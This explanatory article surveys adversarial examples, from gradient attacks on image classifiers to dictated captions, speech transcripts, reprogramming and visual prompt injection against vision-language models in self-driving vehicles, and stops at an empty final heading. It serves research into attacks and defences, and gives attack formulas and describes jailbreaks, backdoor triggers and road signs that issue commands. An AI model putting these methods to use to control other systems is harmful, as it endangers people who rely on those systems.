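# Adversarial examples: from causing errors to controlling what a system does

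## What an adversarial example is and how one is made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model produces an output its designers did not intend. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint to see, which cause an image classifier to label them wrongly. It is less clear whether attackers can also choose a meaningful output for the model to produce, such as a sentence, an action or a driving route, and how much danger that would add in safety-critical systems, especially self-driving vehicles.

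### Discovery

Spammers were disguising suspicious words to get past learned filters long before anyone had a general theory of such evasion. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted 2017) introduced a general method. It attacked classifiers that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious by counting keywords. The algorithm lowered a file's "malicious" score step by step by adding keywords, up to a set limit. It could not remove any, since that tends to break the file. Linear classifiers almost always passed the malware after five to ten additions. Neural networks looked much harder to fool because their scores were nearly flat away from the decision boundary, which left the search no slope to follow. Once the team added a term that drew the search towards files resembling harmless ones, it got past the networks far more often.

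Later that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness in deep networks for image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples". The method searched for a very small change to an image that would make the network give a label the researchers had chosen. In one set of illustrations, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Researchers could therefore already choose which wrong answer a network gave, at least from a fixed list of labels, when the term was coined.

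A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster attack and an explanation of why it works. Its picture of a panda, which a network labelled a gibbon after the attack, became the field's standard illustration. The attack changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

### Following the gradient

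An image classifier takes a long list of pixel values and computes a probability for each label. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal parameters, whereas an attacker adjusts the image instead.

Both jobs use the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. OpenAI's post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure as taking a picture of an airplane, testing which direction in "picture space" makes "cat" more probable, and pushing the picture slightly that way.

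The push needs a limit, or the attacker could simply swap in a photograph of a cat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as an optimisation problem over a set of allowed changes. In its commonest form the problem is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the original image, y its correct label and δ the change to the image. The bound ε is the most that any one pixel's value may change. Other attacks limit the number of altered pixels, or the overall distance between the original and altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three measures and acknowledge that none matches human perception perfectly.

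The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, approximates the answer in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore moves by its full allowance in the direction that increases the loss. Implementations then clip any value outside the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes.

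One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes as the image changes. The iterated version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, although here it is used to increase the loss.

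The result of a search like this seems to depend little on luck, even though the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out an isolated higher peak. For an attacker with access to the model, finding an error within the bound is therefore mostly routine computation.

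### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. If the attacker adds a change δ, the score becomes w·x + w·δ. If each input can change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all the small contributions have the same sign. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

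A 100-by-100 grey image gives a linear model 10,000 inputs, one per pixel. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05 and an attacker changes each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a rise from −2.5 to +2.5 increases the probability of a class from about 8% to about 92%. With 100 inputs, the same change to each input would raise the score by only 0.05, too little to notice.

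Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because its effects mostly cancel. If all 10,000 weights have size 0.05, noise that moves each input by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.05, a hundredth of the worst case. This is why a model can handle rain, grain and blur well and still fail on a change a person can barely see.

Tests on a real linear classifier supported the theory. The classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the one-step attack, which could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. One such network misclassified 89.4% of digits under the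 same attack, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacks described so far are mostly untargeted: any wrong output will do. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong output. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year history of the field, uses the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific" for the same distinction. The mathematics barely changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, set the two versions out in parallel, and the targeted one-step attack is:

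x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y*))

The attacker's choice y* replaces the correct label y, and a minus sign replaces the plus. The loss now measures how far the model's output is from y*, and the attacker reduces it.

Carlini and Wagner refined the idea with an attack that minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, c is a constant that balances the two terms, and f is zero or below exactly when the model gives the target label. They compared seven versions of f on handwritten digits, and some failed on most of the harder targets. One of the best used the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any other label. It succeeded every time, even when the target was the most difficult of the nine wrong digits.

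Some target classes are harder to reach than others. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen class. This always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They thought success might fall as the number of classes grew. When they fed a similar network plain noise with no target, about half of its false positives were frogs and none were airplanes. A high error rate is therefore weak evidence about *which* errors an attacker can choose to cause.

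In the formula, y* can be any output, not just a label, as long as the attacker can write a loss for it and compute the gradient. The search may still fail to find an input that produces that output, and producing it may not amount to control.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues built their experiments around one. An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, because an attacker who can change every pixel after the camera captures the image has a far easier job than one who can only alter an object in the street.

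The main division by attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, which use the model's internal parameters, and black-box attacks, which do not. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) further divides black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based attacks. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends inputs and sees the model's numerical scores, which show whether a small change helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer.

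The other black-box method is transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works against a different one. The attacker trains or borrows a substitute, computes gradients on it, and sends the resulting image to the real target. OpenAI notes that hiding the target's gradient doesn't prevent this, because the target still makes errors and the substitute helps the attacker find them. Biggio and colleagues had done much the same with malware in 2013, and their attacks using a substitute trained on just 100 files worked nearly as well as those using full knowledge of the target.

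*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that attacks transfer between models at rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data. Liu and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Untargeted images made for one network caused errors in the others between 61% and 95% of the time, with fairly large changes to the pixels. Targeted images made with existing methods also caused errors in other networks, but almost never the error the attacker had chosen. The team got a large share of targeted attacks to transfer only by optimising against several networks at once. Some of those images also worked on Clarifai, a commercial recognition service whose model they had never seen. The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer matters for claims of control because real attackers will often lack the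 target's parameters.

These papers do not settle why transfer happens. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so one harmful direction works against many of them. Liu and colleagues found that this did not hold for their larger networks, whose gradients pointed in unrelated directions. The boundaries between labels did line up well across those networks, which Liu and colleagues offered as a partial explanation for transfer.

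A patch attack limits the change to one region of the image but allows the pixels there to take any value. The patch is usually conspicuous, but an attacker can print it and stick it on something, and can optimise it over many scenes so that it does not depend on one exact photograph. OpenAI's post described the worry that has driven much of this work, which is that stickers or paint could make a vehicle mistake a stop sign for another sign.

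### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is met. It should be reported with the rate at which the same outcome occurs without an attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an untargeted attacker can "succeed" on the other 20% of images without changing them. A reported success rate of 30% against that classifier would mean the attack had added ten percentage points.

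A random change of equal size is a useful further control. Szegedy and colleagues used one when they tested whether handwritten digits altered to fool one network also fooled others. The altered digits produced error rates of 5.1% to 26.2%, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of the same strength and about 2% for unaltered digits. Transfer therefore raised the error rate, but at the low end by only about three percentage points. Liu and colleagues instead tested only images that all five of their networks had first labelled correctly.

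For a targeted attack the baseline is usually low, because a particular wrong answer seldom turns up by accident. Who picked the target matters more, because some wrong labels are easier to produce than others. Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest, and the weaker methods do far better on the easiest than on the hardest.

### How a vision-language model turns an image into text

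Much of the evidence on dictated output comes from vision-language models, which take an image together with some text, usually a question or an instruction, and answer in text. In a typical design an image encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. A connecting layer translates those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes picture and text as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. There is no fixed list of labels: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer ten tokens long has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms, nearly all of them gibberish. Yet every computation from the pixels to the token probabilities has a gradient.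 A white-box attacker can therefore write down a sentence, y*₁ to y*ₖ, and define the loss as

L = −Σⱼ log p(y*ⱼ | image, prompt, y*₁ … y*ⱼ₋₁)

which is low when the model finds each token of that sentence probable given the ones before it. The attacker then lowers this loss by changing the pixels, with the same minus-sign update that serves for a targeted attack on a classifier.

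## What it means to control a meaningful output

An attacker who lowers the loss for a sentence has made that sentence more probable, which is not yet control over what the model says. Output control is the attacker's ability to choose, reliably and from many possibilities, what the system puts out. It has four conditions:

- The output means something to whoever or whatever acts on it.
- The attacker chose that output in advance.
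- The attacker could have chosen many others instead.
- The output comes about reliably.

Whether an output is meaningful depends on what receives it. A list of steering angles is unreadable to a passenger, but it is the input a steering motor needs. The motor accepts only numbers, so a fluent sentence has no effect on it. Choosing the output in advance matters because a model under attack makes many errors, and some will look sinister by chance.

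*Devil in the Lens* (2026), on attacks that place readable text in view of wearable cameras, puts reliability into a formula. The attacker looks for the text that does best on average:

π* = arg max E[A(f(q, g(x; π)))], averaged over questions q from Q

Here π is the text with its position, size and orientation, and g(x; π) is the scene x with that text in it. Q is the range of questions a user is likely to ask in such a scene, f is the model, and A measures whether the answer meets the attacker's objective. The formula averages over questions because the attacker doesn't know which one the user will ask. In *CHAI*, a study of attacks on drones and robot vehicles, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimise over several pictures of a scene because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will capture.

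On a road, the average would also have to cover weather, distance and speed. Sending a vehicle along a chosen route takes a series of chosen outputs. If each of ten outputs occurred 90% of the time, independently of the others, the full series would occur only about 35% of the time.

Whether anyone has met these conditions depends on how strictly one reads them. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) gives a text input that makes LLaMA-7b-chat, a small open language model, generate the paper's own abstract. Ten months later, *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) still stated that nobody had demonstrated complete control of a model's outputs by adversarial means. The two papers can both be right, because generating one chosen paragraph from one model shows control of a meaningful output but doesn't establish how many other paragraphs the attacker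 could have produced, or how often.

### Grades of effect

Attacks differ in how much of the system's behavior the attacker can choose. Most of the examples below come from *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

| Grade | What the attacker decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | That something goes wrong | Fake detections make a perception system too slow to keep track of other cars |
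| Targeted wrong label | Which wrong answer, from a fixed list | A laser changes the colour that a model reads from a traffic light |
| Chosen structured output | The content of a sentence, a set of coordinates or a map of the scene | Altered pixels make a vision-language model give a sentence the attacker wrote |
| Chosen action | Which command the system issues | Painted lines make a driving model steer the wrong way at a junction |
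| Chosen physical outcome | What the machine ends up doing | A drone stops following a person and follows a flying patch instead |

Choosing a system's action doesn't guarantee a chosen physical outcome, which also depends on the road, the brakes and other drivers. A higher grade also isn't always more harmful. Slowing the perception system is only disruption, yet Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that the attack led to crashes in a simulator with a 95% success rate.

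### Counting the choice in bits

We can measure how broad a choice is by counting the available outputs. Picking one of N outputs takes log₂ N bits, which is about 3.3 bits for a classifier with 10 labels and about 10 bits for one with 1,000. A steering command with 90 one-degree settings takes about 6.5 bits. A free string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 20 × log₂ 50,000, or about 312 bits.

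The same measure distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, write the attacker's goal as F(x + δ) ∈ T, where F is the classifier and T is the set of labels the attacker would accept. In a targeted attack, T contains one label, and in an untargeted attack it contains every label except the original. The attacker's choice therefore amounts to log₂(N/|T|) bits, where N is the total number of labels and |T| is the number in T. With 10 labels, a targeted attack gives 3.3 bits and an untargeted one 0.15. With 1,000 labels, the untargeted figure falls to about 0.001.

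The 312 bits are a ceiling, because they count gibberish as well as any sensible strings that no altered image will produce. An attacker who can get only a thousand different sentences out of a model has 10 bits, the same as with a large classifier. (Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this kind of control in bits.)

The number of bits does not measure the danger, however. The choice between braking and proceeding is one bit, but the wrong choice at a pedestrian crossing can kill someone. A dictated paragraph might contain a thousand bits and do no harm if it goes into a log that nobody reads.

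Dreossi and colleagues offer a better way to find the errors that matter. Their example is an emergency braking system that should always keep a car more than two metres from an obstacle. They analyse the system twice, assuming first that its image classifier is always right and then that it is always wrong. They search for errors in the conditions where the car stays safe in the first analysis but not in the second, because a classification error there could violate the two-metre requirement. Their search on one standard network found the same sort of mistake with two cars. One was too far away to be a hazard, but the other was close by and slightly on the wrong side of the road, so misclassifying it could have led to a violation.

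### Grading errors by distance

Another proposal is to grade an error by how far the wrong label is from the right one. *An Investigation of Bounded Misclassification for Operational Security of Deep Neural Networks* (Sengupta, Dudley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a military drone that sees a yellow school bus. If the drone mistakes the bus for a cab, it still won't target it, but if it mistakes the bus for an enemy tank, it may. The paper scores the similarity of two labels from 0 to 1. For photographs, the scores come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A golden retriever scores 0.333 against a Labrador, 0.111 against a cat and 0.0625 against a beer bottle. For handwritten digits on a cheque, 1 scores 0.875 against 2 but 0.125 against 9, because reading a 1 as a 9 costs the bank more.

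The team then trained networks to keep their wrong answers close to the correct digit. Errors did cluster closer to it, but accuracy under random noise fell from about 41% to 17.5%. Under adversarial noise, the new network was right 13.8% of the time, which is better than the ordinary network's 1.8% but still far too low to call a defence. Many of the new network's errors were on 3 and 8, for reasons the team could not explain.

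The idea is sound, but a fixed table of distances is a poor substitute for knowing what decision the output will be used for. On a cheque, reading the first digit of $1,000 as a 2 costs $1,000, while reading the last digit of $1,001 as a 9 costs $8, yet the table rates the second error as much worse. The distances are also symmetric, so missing a real stop sign gets the same score as seeing one that isn't there, although missing one is usually more dangerous. Finally, distance measures only how bad an error is, not whether the attacker chose it.

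### Hard cases

A patch might make a detector miss a stop sign. The attacker chose that effect, the vehicle may act on it, and the patch may work nearly every time. But the attacker can only choose whether to hide the sign, which is one bit of control, so the patch fails the breadth condition and counts as a hiding attack rather than output control. Hiding attacks can still be lethal. The failures in the 2024 taxonomy include running a stop sign and hitting pedestrians, also in simulation.

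An image that always makes a model answer with the same sentence doesn't, by itself, let an attacker choose the output. It shows control only if the attacker made it with a method that also works for other sentences, rather than finding it by chance. An attacker who can pick any sentence and then make an image for it controls the output, even though each image works for only one sentence. A claim of control therefore needs tests on many targets, preferably chosen by someone other than the attacker.

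A sign reading "turn left" can give an attacker control of a meaningful output, even though it involves no gradients or hidden patterns. If a vehicle reads the sign as an order and obeys, the attacker could have chosen a different order by writing something else, and the designers presumably did not want passers-by to give orders. Reliability is less certain, since Burbano and colleagues found that the same word could fail or succeed depending on the colours of the sign. Breadth is also limited, because a vehicle with eight possible manoeuvres can express only three bits at a time, although the sign could carry hundreds of bits of text.

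A real stop sign that someone has put up illegally will very reliably make a self-driving car stop. It isn't an adversarial example, because the designers intended the car to stop at stop signs, and a human driver would stop too. It is still a useful baseline, because an elaborate attack adds danger only if it achieves something that a stolen road sign would not. Projected images of signs and pedestrians, which also appear in the taxonomy, fall somewhere between this case and an adversarial example, because the model correctly recognises the picture but treats it as a real object.

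### Related attacks that are not the same thing

The word "semantic" in the title of an attack paper often describes the change to the input rather than the output. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues edited photographs of faces, for instance by adding glasses or changing the apparent age, until a classifier got the person's gender wrong. Editing one attribute cut the classifier's accuracy to between 14% and 52%, and one version of the attack that edited three attributes cut it to between 1% and 3%. In those tests, taking the worst of ten random edits left accuracy at 81% or more, although with a different image generator and five attributes, random edits did more damage than the attack. The edits were meaningful to a person, but the attack aimed only to cause an error. Because the classifier had only two labels, causing an error also determined which label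 it gave, so the attackers controlled at most one bit of the output.

An attacker can also alter meaningful features of an input to get a chosen output. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) edited features such as hair colour so that a face-verification model would accept one person's picture as a particular other person. This attack succeeded 67.7% of the time on a commercial service that they had not queried while building the attack. They also steered the output of a model that locates facial features toward coordinates they had chosen. In street scenes, they inserted an object that made a model overlook a nearby pedestrian, which is another hiding attack.

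Visual prompt injection is readable text placed in a scene so that a model treats it as an instruction. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the older textual forms. In direct injection, the attacker writes into the model's prompt, and in indirect injection, the model picks up the instruction from outside material such as a web page. Text in a street scene is indirect injection that reaches the model through a camera instead of a web page. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that earlier studies often call these attacks typographic. That term also covers text that biases an answer without giving an instruction, such as a misleading label on an object.

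Unlike pixel attacks, which exploit a model's sensitivity to small numerical changes, prompt injection exploits its ability to read. It is a method that can produce several of the grades above. Ling and colleagues state the attacker's goal as a particular outcome y*, which would be a chosen output, but an instruction to ignore the user would be plain disruption.

A jailbreak makes a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is often the user, and will usually accept any harmful answer. The attacker may control only a single bit, whether the model refuses or complies, and the model then composes the text itself. A successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the attacker could also have dictated the answer. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) sorts attacks into privacy breaches, compromised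 integrity, disrupted availability and misuse. Jailbreaks belong mainly under misuse, while dictated false outputs belong under compromised integrity.

A backdoor attack, unlike an adversarial example, requires tampering with the model's training. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. In one of the taxonomy's cases, a mark on a billboard made a simulated car turn right and leave the road. The attacker chose that action, but had to choose it before the model was finished.

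### Consequences aimed at and consequences observed

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also distinguish model-level attacks, which make one model fail, from system-level attacks, which manipulate the vehicle's surroundings so that the whole vehicle breaks its functional or safety requirements. Any claim about vehicles needs this distinction. Like error-specific and error-generic attacks on a model, attacks on the whole vehicle can be failure-specific, meant to cause a particular failure such as sudden braking, or failure-generic, meant to cause any failure.

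The team began with 9,748 papers and kept 21. They list 14 of these as targeted, meaning that the attackers caused a particular model error to produce a particular failure of the vehicle. They list five as untargeted. One paper is in both lists and three are in neither. In the untargeted papers, the attackers caused some error and then recorded what the vehicle did, so the consequences were "just observed, but not controlled". The attack that slowed down perception is in this group, even though it caused crashes.

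Two-thirds of the papers aimed at a consequence, but there are reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong evidence of control. The team kept only papers that reported a failure of the vehicle, so the 21 papers can't be used to estimate how often attacks on a model cause one. Most of the tests took place in simulators, and most attackers had full access to the model. The distinction between intended and observed consequences is also unclear. Attack specificity was among the categories that reviewers initially disagreed on most, and the drone that followed a patch, perhaps the clearest case of a chosen outcome, is missing from both lists.

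The attacks had narrow aims. The taxonomy lists only six outcomes for the vehicles: hitting another vehicle, hitting an object, hitting a pedestrian, losing the path, changing speed, and ignoring a sign or light. A choice among six outcomes carries about 2.6 bits of information. Causing a crash is a much more limited form of control than choosing a vehicle's route.

### The argument for escalation

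Escalation is a rise in what attackers can reliably choose, or in how far their choice carries through to real consequences. The case that it adds serious danger runs in six steps:

1. Attackers can dictate rich outputs, such as sentences or sequences of actions, and not just labels.
2. The inputs that do this work in the physical world, through a real camera, as well as in image files.
3. Control of the model carries through to the machine.
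4. Newer designs make all this easier.
5. Defences do not keep pace.
6. Someone has a reason to use such an attack instead of a simpler one.

The danger depends on all six steps holding together. An attacker who can dictate the system's exact sentence does little harm if the attack works only in an image file, or if the vehicle's planner never receives the sentence. If each step had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold about 26% of the time.

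The steps are not really independent, though, and newer designs could affect several at once. Burbano and colleagues argue that commands on a sign can work only on a system with a vision-language model, because simpler perception networks do not follow written instructions. In a small test with pictures of a tiger, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that larger models generally followed text embedded in the image better. However, Ling and colleagues observe that vision-language models are still mostly too slow for safety-critical control of a car and serve mainly as auxiliary components. While that remains true, an attacker who controls such a model's output does not necessarily control the car.

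## Early evidence: chosen transcripts, chosen scenes and borrowed networks

The first step in the argument for escalation is that attackers can dictate outputs more complex than a single label. The earliest good evidence for this dates from 2017 and 2018, when researchers moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking models that map street scenes, caption photographs and transcribe speech.

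Each of these models puts out many small labels instead of one. A segmentation model gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person. A captioning model picks a word for each position in a sentence, and many speech models of the time picked a character for each fraction of a second. An attacker can write a loss for each small label and add the losses up:

L = Σⱼ ℓ(f(x + δ)ⱼ, y*ⱼ)

Here f(x + δ)ⱼ is the model's output at position j, y*ⱼ is the label the attacker wants there, and ℓ is an ordinary classification loss. The overall loss generalizes the sentence loss for a vision-language model, and the attacker lowers it in the same way.

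Lowering all the losses at once is harder than adding them up, because every small label depends on the same input. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, point out that a change that moves one pixel towards the label the attacker wants can move another pixel away from it. An ordinary loss makes this worse because it still counts pixels that already have the wanted label. They therefore ignored any pixel that the network already gave the wanted label with enough confidence. Later attacks on captions and speech used similar remedies.

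### Chosen scenes

Metzen and colleagues attacked a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 classes of object. They computed a single pattern from 2,975 training images, then added it to 500 images not used to compute it. In their first experiment, they tried to make the network output the same street layout, taken from an unrelated photograph, for every image. With changes of at most 10 brightness levels per pixel, which people notice only on close inspection, 91.0% of the pixels in the new images got the class the attackers wanted. With a limit of 2 levels, the figure was 60.9%. Some of these pixels would probably have matched without the attack, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, but the paper gives no figure for unaltered images.

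In the second experiment, the pattern had to remove pedestrians and leave everything else unchanged. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so weighting every pixel equally mostly rewarded preserving the background, and the resulting pattern hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. When the team gave those pixels nearly all the weight, the pattern hid 92% of them and preserved 86% of the background. This is a concern for emergency braking systems, but the 92% refers to pixels rather than whole pedestrians, and a few leftover pixels might still be enough for a vehicle to brake.

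A map of 1,024 by 512 pixels with 19 classes could in principle carry about 2.2 million bits, but the fixed-scene experiment used only one target map, so it barely tested how many maps an attacker could choose from. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence that an attacker can choose from varied outputs. Its attacks made another segmentation network output the map of a different street and, in one case, the outline of a cartoon character. They also made a model that locates people's joints report a person lying down when the photograph showed someone standing. The attacks' reliability is harder to judge, because the paper's tables show how faint the changes were but not how many of the chosen maps and poses the networks reproduced.

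Houdini is also the name of the loss they used. People grade these systems with measures that have no useful gradient, such as the share of joints placed within a set distance of the right spot. The Houdini loss multiplies the grade by a term that does have one:

L = P(s(y) − s(ŷ) < γ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

In an attack that aims only to cause errors, y is the correct output and ŷ is the model's current output. The model's scores for them are s(y) and s(ŷ), γ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and ℓ is the error as the graders measure it. The probability changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker can use its gradient to adjust the input. As the model becomes more confident in ŷ, the probability approaches 1 and the loss approaches ℓ. In a targeted attack, y is the output the attacker wants, and the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it.

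### Chosen captions

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Show-and-Tell, a model that captions photographs. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked another photograph at random and used the model's caption for it as the target. After the attack, the model's caption matched the target word for word in 95.8% of cases. In one example, the model captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." An easier version of the attack required only one, two or three chosen keywords, in any order, and succeeded between 96.0% and 97.5% of the time.

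Random targets make this a much better test of control than a few striking pictures. However, all the targets were sentences the model already produced. Chen and colleagues explain that the model could not generate a passive sentence if its training captions contained none.

They also tried attacking only the image classifier that supplies the captioning model with visual features, but this gave them poor control over the captions. Two standard attacks changed the classifier's label to the chosen one every time. Only 34.5% of the resulting captions for one attack, and 22.4% for the other, contained a word related to the new label, even counting terms as loose as "food" for broccoli.

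### Chosen transcripts

Controlling the output at first looked harder for speech. Cisse and colleagues could only approximate a chosen transcript, and only when it sounded like the real words. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier", and the model produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the recording, the model's transcript was wrong but not necessarily closer to the target.

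Part of the difficulty is alignment. A speech network of this type divides a recording into short frames and, for each one, gives a probability to every character and to a blank. The software then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. With six frames and an underscore for the blank, "ccaatt", "c_a_tt" and "__cat_" all become "cat", and so do 81 other sequences. An attacker knows which sentence the model should produce but not which frame should carry which letter. The usual training loss for such networks, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), gets round this by adding up the probabilities of all the possible alignments:

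L = −log Σ_{a ∈ A(t)} ∏ᵢ pᵢ(aᵢ | x + δ)

A(t) is the set of frame-by-frame sequences that reduce to the target sentence t, and pᵢ(aᵢ | x + δ) is the probability the network gives to character aᵢ in frame i. A standard algorithm computes the sum without listing every sequence.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) lowered this loss for DeepSpeech, an open speech-recognition network, while keeping the change to the recording quiet. They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. All 1,000 attempts produced the chosen transcript exactly. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it.

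They then made the changes quieter in two steps. The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes that strengthen letters that are already right, so they used it only to find a first working attack and see which frame carried which letter. They kept that alignment fixed and switched to a loss that ignores a frame once the wanted character has the highest score. The average change fell to 38 decibels below the recording. But the quieter attacks worked reliably only with the simplest method of turning frame probabilities into text. With a more thorough search for the best sentence, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original without matching the target exactly.

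DeepSpeech processes 50 frames of audio a second and can output at most one character per frame. Carlini and Wagner reached that limit, although with louder changes to the audio. With about 26 possible characters per frame, that is about 235 bits per second. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences they chose, and speech as silence, which was the easiest target.

One-step attacks, which work well on images, could cause transcription errors but did not produce chosen transcripts. Following the first gradient helped only at first, because the speech network's output is too nonlinear as the sound changes. The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, that small changes add up in a nearly linear model, therefore fits transcription errors better than it fits chosen transcripts.

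### Borrowed networks

All these attacks aim at a particular output. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) looked for one fixed alteration that would make an image classifier do a different job. The simplest job they tried was counting squares. They drew one to ten squares in a small picture, surrounded it with a computed pattern, and fed the result to a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They read the first ten classes as numbers, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

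The attacker wants g(x̃) ≈ h(f(x̃ + P)) for every small picture x̃, where g is the new task, f is the unchanged network, P is the surrounding pattern, and h is the list that translates labels into answers. The attacker computes P once, using examples with known answers, by raising the probability of the label that stands for the right answer. The same P then works on new pictures even if the attacker doesn't know their answers, so the attacker has chosen a whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

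The team tried this on six networks. Accuracy was 97.6% to 99.99% at counting and 95.0% to 97.5% at reading handwritten digits that weren't used to compute the pattern. Scrambling the digits' pixels made almost no difference, so the networks were not relying on any resemblance between digits and photographs. Accuracy was lower, at 58.6% to 69.1%, for sorting small colour photographs into ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. Adversarial training, a common defence that adds attacked images to the training data, had little effect, and one network trained this way still read 97.5% of digits correctly.

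A linear model could not be reprogrammed this way. Its score for a picture x̃ with the pattern P would be v·x̃ + w·P, where v and w are fixed weights, so the pattern would add the same constant to the score for every picture. That could push the model towards one answer but could not change how the score depends on the picture. Reprogramming requires a network in which the pattern and the picture interact.

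It is less clear how much the network's training contributes. Elsayed and colleagues found that five of their six designs read digits badly with random weights instead of trained ones, and concluded that the original task matters. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) set up one type of layer more carefully and reprogrammed six untrained designs to accuracies not far below those of trained networks. They also proved that some simple random networks can reach almost any accuracy on an artificial two-class task. The attacker may therefore be using the network's general computing capacity more than anything it has learned.

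Reprogramming gives an attacker impressive control, but the attacker supplies the whole input and translates the answers. The threat that Elsayed and colleagues describe most directly is theft of computing power, such as using a photo service to solve the puzzles that keep out spam accounts. Reprogramming would give an attacker little control over a car, because the car doesn't translate labels such as "ostrich" into manoeuvres. Researchers have since used the method for ordinary tasks such as classifying medical images. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), a survey, groups it with prompting because both change what a model does without changing its parameters.

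### What happened to the limits

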